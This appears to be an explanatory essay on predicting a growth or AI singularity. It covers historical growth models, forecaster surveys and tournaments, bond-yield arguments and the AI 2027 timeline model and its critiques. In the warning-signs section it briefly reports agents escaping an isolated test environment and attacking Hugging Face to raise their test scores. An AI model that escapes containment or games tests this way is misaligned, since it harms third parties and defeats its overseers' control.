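Here s and B set how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ allows for steady decay. A shock such as an epidemic lowers output and slows subsequent growth, so one bad century can delay later increases in output. Given output at one date, the model assigns a probability to each possible level of output at the next date in the series. Roodman chose the parameter values that made the actual sequence from 10,000 BCE to 2019 most probable. The best estimate of B was 0.55, which makes r 1.55 and means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

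*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses its fitted model to simulate alternative histories. In one that starts in 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman gives a 95 percent range of ±16 years for the median. Like the error bars of 1960, this range assumes the equation is right. Other reasonable choices of data put the median at 2041 or 2060. The same model gives 2175 when fitted to population, and puts the explosion before 6600 BCE when fitted to output per person.

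Adding newer data also moves the date later. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. The date moved because the economy grew more slowly than the formula for t* requires. To reach infinity in 2047 with r at 1.55, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. In Roodman's data it grew by about 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, and at that rate the formula gives a date in the late 2060s.

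Roodman found other signs that the equation is missing something. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and every value since 1990 was surprisingly low. Such runs of high or low values would be rare if shocks were independent, but we would expect them if growth changes in episodes, as Hanson supposed.

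Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He points out that innovations take time to spread, that people change their behaviour when conditions change, and that production needs energy and natural resources. When he changed a related model so that economic activity depletes resources, output took off and then collapsed to zero. He therefore takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might explode or implode.

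His theoretical argument is stronger than the date. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of output. Suppose an economy invests part of its output in technology as well as in workers and machines. If all of these double, output quadruples, because twice as many workers and machines each produce twice as much. The next round of investment is then four times as large. In Roodman's example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. Since steady growth depends on a special assumption that acceleration does not need, two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are a weaker guarantee of future steady growth than they seem.

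### Looking for the next transition in recent data

Another approach is to look for changes in the economy that should come before a take-off. Nordhaus (2017) did this with American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defining the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace labour. If they replace it poorly, labour becomes the bottleneck and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. If they replace it well, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The economy is then mostly information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation where this capital improves by 10 percent a year and replaces labour fairly easily, growth takes off after about 70 years.

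Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The economy passed two and failed three, and the result of the sixth was ambiguous. Under the model, productivity growth should be rising, but it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income, one of the two tests passed, had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive when this share reaches 80 percent, which would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the recent trend continued. The other test that the economy passed gave a date more than a century away.

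Nordhaus's dates may be too late, because he extended slow trends at a constant pace even though the hypothesis he was testing is that they speed up. They may also be too early, because some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement errors.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests to July 2026. It keeps three of them, drops three and adds new measures such as interest rates and electricity generation.

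| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped, could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
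| Official figures miss productivity growth | Failed | Dropped, hard to measure |

Of the lab's 12 indicators, the researchers rate two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and they see "no decisive evidence" of one so far. The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound, because both indicators merely continue an old upward trend. That counts as evidence because the researchers compare recent values with each indicator's level around 2010.

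Economists also disagree about the productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, thought AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. The economy had kept growing in 2025, while official statisticians had cut their count of new jobs for the year from 584,000 to 181,000. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data yet. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, attributes the recent gains to falling hours of work, whereas output rose rapidly from the first year of the 1990s boom. By July, Brynjolfsson's lab had found no break in productivity growth.

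### Lists of milestones

Some writers have looked for the pattern in the dates of great events, which avoids having to estimate ancient output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted a list by Theodore Modis that runs from the origin of the Galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently made a similar list, from the beginning of life to the information revolution. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, turned the gaps between milestones into a rate and found that Modis's list closely follows a simple hyperbola:

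milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is exact. The R² is only 0.28 for an exponential curve, which is how Kurzweil had described the acceleration. Panov's list gives a blow-up date of 2027.

However, the way people choose milestones could produce this result by itself. On Korotayev's curve, the gap after each milestone is slightly less than half the time remaining until 2029. A milestone 10 billion years before that date is followed by one at about 5 billion, then 2.6 billion, and so on down to decades. People know far more about recent events and tend to think them more important. If they choose a few from the last 10 billion years, a few from the last billion and a few from the last century, the list will follow a hyperbola, and the blow-up date will fall near the time they made the list. A historian who worked this way in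 1900 would probably have found a singularity due early in the twentieth century.

Change may really have accelerated, but this method would show acceleration even if it had not. The agreement between the two lists adds little evidence, because Modis and Panov compiled them within about two years of each other. Korotayev himself sees no reason to expect an enormous acceleration around 2029. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which development slows.

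### How much the old figures can support

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all rely on estimates of populations that were never counted. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates all three use, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman uses error margins of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

Ancient incomes are even less certain. Roodman assumes $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and fills many later gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think average incomes in Europe rose. He also found an apparent mistake in one of the two prehistoric population estimates that Hanson used. The source paper gives half a million people, but its figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million.

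*Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) challenges the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. Ben Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of very different economies. In the comments on his post, he suggests that growth within each era was probably irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed. If so, the old data contain no regular acceleration from which to calculate the date of the next transition.

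Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because a blow-up does not require r to be as high as 2. When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures by their error margins, his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This check covers estimates that are all too high or all too low, but not irregular errors, which could hide a step or create a false one. Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes and that all of them may be over. He adds that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may be no better than informal argument.

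Even the number of transitions depends on what economists measure. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The gap between these breaks shrank from 180 years to 100. If it had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the next break would have come in about 1986, but Philippon's model has none then.

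The slowdown since the 1960s is the most serious problem for anyone who extrapolates the earlier acceleration. The blog essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) shows the economy's doubling time falling towards zero along a nearly straight line for most of history. Kremer's mechanism explains what changed. Extra output used to support more people, who produced more ideas, but then richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems can do research, extra output could again buy more researchers, and Roodman considers AI the most likely cause of another explosion. But the date would then depend on when AI becomes good enough at research, and historical data on harvests and birth rates contain no information about that.

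### Jumps in technology

Technology offers many more cases than world output does. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a trend that has been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

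They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of a century or more, but in many cases the earlier trend was too unclear to be confident that the new point departed from it. Only 14 jumps were both large and clear. Ten events caused them, and they appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy per weight of explosive by roughly 7,000 years' progress at once, while the performance of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years.

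These numbers give only a rough base rate for AI. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound. Trends averaged 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which implies about a 3 percent chance of one in the next 30 years. But 1.4 percent of all new data points were such jumps, which implies a chance of about a third over 30 years for a trend with one new data point a year. The two estimates differ because many of the trends cover long periods with few records, and the study doesn't show which estimate suits a fast-moving technology.

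Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the expected trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped 11 times between 1637 and 1876 when measured against linear or exponential growth, but never by more than ten years' worth of expected progress when measured against a hyperbola. Hanson and Roodman differ over the industrial revolution in much the same way. Most of these technological jumps are sudden gains, after which progress may continue at its old pace, whereas farming and industry changed the pace of growth. A few of the technologies also changed pace. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a jump in 1987, compared with 0.41 before.

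The best-supported conclusion is that the pace of growth can change by a factor of a hundred or more, even after a long period of stability. Farming lasted for thousands of years before industry overtook it. The estimated dates for the next transition are much less useful. Hanson's run from 1963 to 2162, Roodman's from 2041 to 2175 if population is included, and Nordhaus's tests suggest about 2100 or later. A planner could reasonably use these dates to reject a forecast that rules out another transition this century, but not to choose between 2040 and 2090.

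## How well have forecasters predicted the date?

Growth curves and economic history contain little information about AI itself. People who build or follow the technology know much more about it, and for over sixty years some of them have been predicting when it will arrive.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | By 1985 | Did not happen |
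| I. J. Good, 1966 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | More likely than not by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer reaches the human level and can pass for a person in conversation | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

The forecasts describe different events. Good's machine is far above the human level, whereas Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 requires only a machine that reaches it. Kurzweil defines the singularity, which he expects in 2045, as the year when newly created machine intelligence is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He could therefore be right about 2029 and wrong about 2045. Vinge's range of dates ends in four years. AI systems already outperform people at many intellectual tasks,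 and a few writers believe the point has passed, but people still direct AI research.

Vinge named calendar years so that his prediction would not keep moving. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising such machines within thirty years. The hardware forecast behind Vinge's range was disputed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought existing computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 66 years.

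All the failed predictions in the table were too early, because no one can show that a prediction is too late until the event happens. For example, no one can yet show that a forecast of 2150 is wrong. The record therefore makes optimists look worse than sceptics, whichever group is closer to the truth. A fairer comparison would use predictions about what happens in the years before the event, which people can already check.

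### Reviews and surveys

*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 past predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates lay 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The paper also mistakenly reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert, and that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction. They agreed with her. The clustering remains, but it doesn't prove that forecasters were guessing dates near enough to be exciting and far enough away to avoid embarrassment, since some of them may have had good reasons for choosing a date twenty years away.

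Such collections include only people who chose to publish a date, a weakness that surveys avoid. Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent probability.

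| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the date researchers forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date they forecast for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year also tended to imply later dates than those who gave a year for a fixed probability. These effects are larger than most of the changes between surveys. They suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think about.

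The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, and researchers had not expected such systems so soon. In 2016, their median date for machines writing good high-school essays was 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. The surveys can measure how much the pace of progress surprised researchers, but not how much progress is left.

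### Tournaments, and forecasters that are machines

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 participants had an incentive to be accurate and would later have their answers scored. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks) at 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100.

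The tournament also asked participants to forecast AI systems' results on several standard tests over the next few years. The institute later found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists in AI 24.6 percent. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 percent, and the specialists at 8.6 percent.

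Both groups underestimated progress, the general forecasters by more. General forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust cautiously, which works well in politics but less well for a technology that is speeding up. The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and their beliefs about the long-run risks, so the short-range results don't show whose long-range views to trust.

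AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments. In February, the platform Metaculus (2026) projected that they could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and they have nearly done so already. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier and far too small a lead to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

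AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models and superforecasters were about level on that benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market does, even if nothing important has happened.

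These contests cover short periods. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring round all concerned events that would be settled between January and May. The Hindustan Times also cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but it amounts to only about eight months. Developers can improve an AI forecaster by giving it old data, asking it about events that have since happened and correcting its mistakes. They can't do this for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, because there are no past cases.

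### What interest rates imply

Investors have more at stake than survey respondents do, and bond prices reveal some of what they expect over decades. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that an approaching transformation should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula covers both cases:

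real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of human extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, then 2 percent growth with no extinction risk gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Raising growth to 20 percent, still with no extinction risk, gives a rate of 21 percent. Keeping growth at 2 percent but adding a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction gives 13 percent.

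Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years.

This is a good argument against the claim that investors are nearly certain of a transformation, but a much weaker one against the claim that they think one fairly likely. Suppose investors in a bond that pays out in 30 years see a 20 percent chance that growth will jump to 20 percent a year after the first decade. If it does jump, everyone will be so rich by the time the bond pays out that the money will mean almost nothing to them. The bond is therefore worth about a fifth less today. But spread over 30 years, that fall in price raises the yearly yield only from 3 percent to 3.7 percent. Even a 50 percent chance raises it only to 5.2 percent. Ten-year real yields in America rose by more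 than two percentage points in 2022 for reasons that had little to do with AI, so an effect of 0.7 points would be very hard to notice.

Other objections concern the formula's assumptions. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs may save more, and people who expect the owners of capital to gain most may save in order to become owners. Both kinds of saving would push rates down. Traders may also not have thought about the question. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone who has thought about it could profit by betting on higher rates, even before the transformation, because the bet pays as soon as other investors come to expect higher rates too. But the bet loses money until then, possibly for many years.

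Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, this means investors came to see explosive growth or catastrophe as less likely. It could also mean that the extra saving outweighs the effect the theory describes, in which case low rates are weak evidence of when investors expect the change.

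### A scenario that stopped in time

Daniel Kokotajlo took a different approach in his August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It describes a future year by year, with each year following from the one before, so readers can check the whole path as well as the date at the end.

Much of Kokotajlo's forecast was accurate. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected chatbots to become widely popular and single training runs to cost $100 million. He also expected developers to get better answers by letting models work through problems in steps, and governments to restrict exports of AI chips. He underestimated progress on the board game Diplomacy. He expected AI systems to play as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero was playing at a strong human level by late 2022. He also gave AI propaganda a large role, but according to the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of his later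 co-authors has acknowledged that it has been less effective than feared.

Kokotajlo had meant to continue past 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI systems were starting to automate AI research in his draft's 2027 chapter, and he found what came next so confusing that he deleted the chapter and published the rest. One successful essay is limited evidence, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember the ones who did well. Still, he succeeded for the years when people were doing the research and existing trends mostly continued, and he gave up at the point where, on Vinge's account, his models should have stopped working.

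### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that does go past that point. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence soon follows. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its authors suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would probably move more slowly. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028 because his forecast allowed for long delays.

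Forecasts of this kind had gone badly wrong before. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, and her median estimate was about 2050. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that better algorithms would increase what a given amount of computing could do by 30 percent a year, when the actual increase was 200 percent. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 4 and about 240.

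*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model that accompanied the scenario, which forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5 percent of the company's computing power. This milestone comes well before superintelligence, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to speed up AI research substantially.

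Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates from METR's measurements of task length. In March 2025 the best AI system succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. They estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, then chose the length an AI would have to reach to be a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Each gave a 40 to 45 percent probability that growth would be faster than exponential, with every doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

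The dates below follow from these central estimates, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Task length needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | December 2028 |

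Lifland and Jurkovic then added time for the system to become cheap and fast enough. They subtracted some time because companies have better models than they release, and because AI would increasingly help with the research. To allow for uncertainty, they ran the model many times, drawing each value from a range around their estimate. Both got a median of 2027, with 80 percent ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

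Their preferred method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks used to compare AI systems with human experts. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the tasks and real work. For example, Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks and 6 months for working without outside feedback. His gaps total more than 40 months at the 2024 pace of progress, but AI assistance would shorten that. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Two or three professional forecasters who supplied their own estimates got 2032. After allowing for factors the forecasting models left out, Lifland moved his date to 2030 and Jurkovic moved his to 2028.

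### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. Its main target was the faster-than-exponential curve, which goes to infinity after 45 months. AI systems on this curve can handle tasks of any length by December 2028 (last row of the table), whatever length a superhuman coder needs. The starting point also makes little difference. When a reader reran the model starting with AI systems that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes, its median was still 2035.

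METR's data again didn't settle which curve to use. Titotal drew six that arguably fit, each with a plausible explanation, and their dates for superhuman coding ranged from 2026 to never. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but instead of the result, the program used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement.

The critique also found a plain error. The program was supposed to increase AI's speedup of research gradually, from a small one in 2025 to a large one when the superhuman coder arrives, but a mistake in the formula made it grow too fast. In one example, research halfway to the goal should have been running at 1.87 times its unaided speed, but the program had it running at 3.06 times. Titotal had noticed that the model, when run backwards, implied that research had recently sped up far more than Jurkovic himself believed.

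Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 and later published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Correcting that formula moved the median by about nine months. With the other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, Lifland's task-length estimate moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

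They did not give up the faster-than-exponential curve, and Lifland now thinks he gave it too little weight. An AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on the length it could handle, so the curve must turn upwards somewhere before that point. Lifland also argues that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that has learned them for a one-year project already has most of what a two-year project needs. In response to this second argument, Titotal said that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

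Lifland's arguments make some upward turn plausible, but they don't show when it begins or why each doubling should be 10 percent shorter rather than 3 or 20. At 3 percent, Lifland's ten-year requirement would be met in about February 2030, nearly two years later than in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the model relies on judgement, but reply that people who refuse to use such models still have to make decisions that depend on the date. Someone who enrols in law school, for example, is betting that lawyers will be needed for some time. This is a fair defence of making an estimate, though it gives no reason to trust the estimate to within a year or two.

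### Where the dates stand now

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives an unusually full record of the two men's changes of mind. These are their median dates for artificial general intelligence, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
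|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Forecasters moved their dates decades earlier and then, during 2025, a few years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By April 2026, the dates were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

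In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on what the comparison includes. In an earlier comparison, AI's contribution to the speed of research was 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading company's revenue was 80 percent of the prediction and later exceeded it.

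By then they no longer relied mainly on task length. Their favourite new method starts from how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at 2 times their unaided speed, that the gain (this multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that automated coding would correspond to a multiple of 20. On those estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, by around May 2028. The current multiple is hard to measure. A study by METR put it between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029.

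Three months later METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

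Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

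Several calculations by Lifland and colleagues support these dates, but the calculations are less independent than they look. The simple ones extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The most detailed one uses only the August model's simulated futures in which progress had already sped up by 1.7 times, and gives a median of February 2027. Those futures were among the least likely few percent of the model's simulations, and the model had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been small in May, the predicted dates moved later.

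The evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can check only part of it. KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

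Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, mostly because of a single report. Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence has ranged over about four years since the end of 2022, even though he has followed the subject more closely than almost anyone. An error of four years matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to act next year, though little to a pension trustee whose projections run to 2100. The forecasters' record gives that government no good reason to rule out an early or a late date.

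## Would there be warning signs, and would people know the point had been passed?

If nobody can predict the date, a government could watch for signs that the change is near. This works only if the signs come early enough to act on and people agree about what they mean. Vinge named several signs he expected in the 1990s, so we can check how they turned out.

### The signs Vinge named

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until the mass unemployment that people had long predicted arrived. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. In 1998, answering his critics, he said the unemployment would have to persist, since workers often move to new sectors. He added that the best research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and that the builders of very large computer systems would turn from conventional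 software engineering to methods more like biology, accepting some of the kind of unpredictability animals have.

One possible warning sign, that AI development would come to resemble biology, has already appeared. Developers do not write the rules that a modern AI system follows. They train a neural network, a set of adjustable numbers, on examples and then run tests to find out what it can do. These systems have also behaved unpredictably. Telling the Future recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get better test scores. But this sign is a poor guide to timing, because neural networks were already winning image-recognition contests in 2012.

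The shortage of researchers has eased in some kinds of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. One team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers were coming. In a small internal poll described by Infobae (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

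People who can decide what to work on are still scarce. Anthropic considers judgement in choosing goals the main gap between its present models and one that could design its own successor. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For the November version, some of the researchers worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

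Lasting technological unemployment has not appeared. In July the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that large American employers were planning to add staff again, some after layoffs. This sign would also be slow to confirm, since economists would have to wait to see whether displaced workers found other jobs. Vinge admitted that ideas might only seem to him to be spreading faster because he was losing his imagination with age.

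A sign is evidence of a coming singularity only if it would be less likely if no singularity were coming. If the automation of research is twice as likely on the way to a singularity as on the way to a plateau, seeing it turns even odds into 2 to 1 in favor of a singularity. Vinge was therefore right to list signs of a plateau too. His *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) mentions enormous software failures and programs that keep growing while bringing less and less benefit.

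He did not expect any warning sign of the final step. The event that set off the runaway might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined one successful experiment transforming the world within hours. The signs he proposed could show at most that the conditions for such an event were in place.

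### Early warnings in natural systems

Climate scientists and ecologists use a more general kind of warning that doesn't require guessing which events to look for. It applies to a system that returns to a normal state after a disturbance, as a lake clears after a storm. If slowly changing conditions push the system towards a tipping point, where the normal state ceases to exist, it usually recovers more and more slowly as it gets closer.

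Write x for the system's distance from its normal state. The simplest model is

dx = −λ × x × dt + σ × dW

The first term pulls x back towards zero at the recovery rate λ, and the second adds random shocks of typical size σ. As λ falls, each shock lasts longer and the next one adds to it. The fluctuations therefore grow, and each year's value comes to resemble the previous year's:

variance = σ² / (2λ)

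correlation between one year and the next = e^(−λ)

| Recovery rate λ (per year) | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Correlation between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 0.5 σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 5 σ² | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69 years | 50 σ² | 0.99 |

At the tipping point, λ reaches zero. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), studies that try to predict when this will happen assume a saddle-node bifurcation, a threshold at which the stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish. Near such a threshold, λ² shrinks in proportion to the distance left. If conditions change steadily, a forecaster can plot λ² against time and extend the line to zero.

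Suppose λ² was 1 in 1950 and 0.6 in 2000. A straight line through those values reaches zero in 2075. But estimates of λ from a few decades of noisy data are rough. If the true value of λ² in 2000 was 0.5, the line reaches zero in 2050, and if it was 0.7, in 2117.

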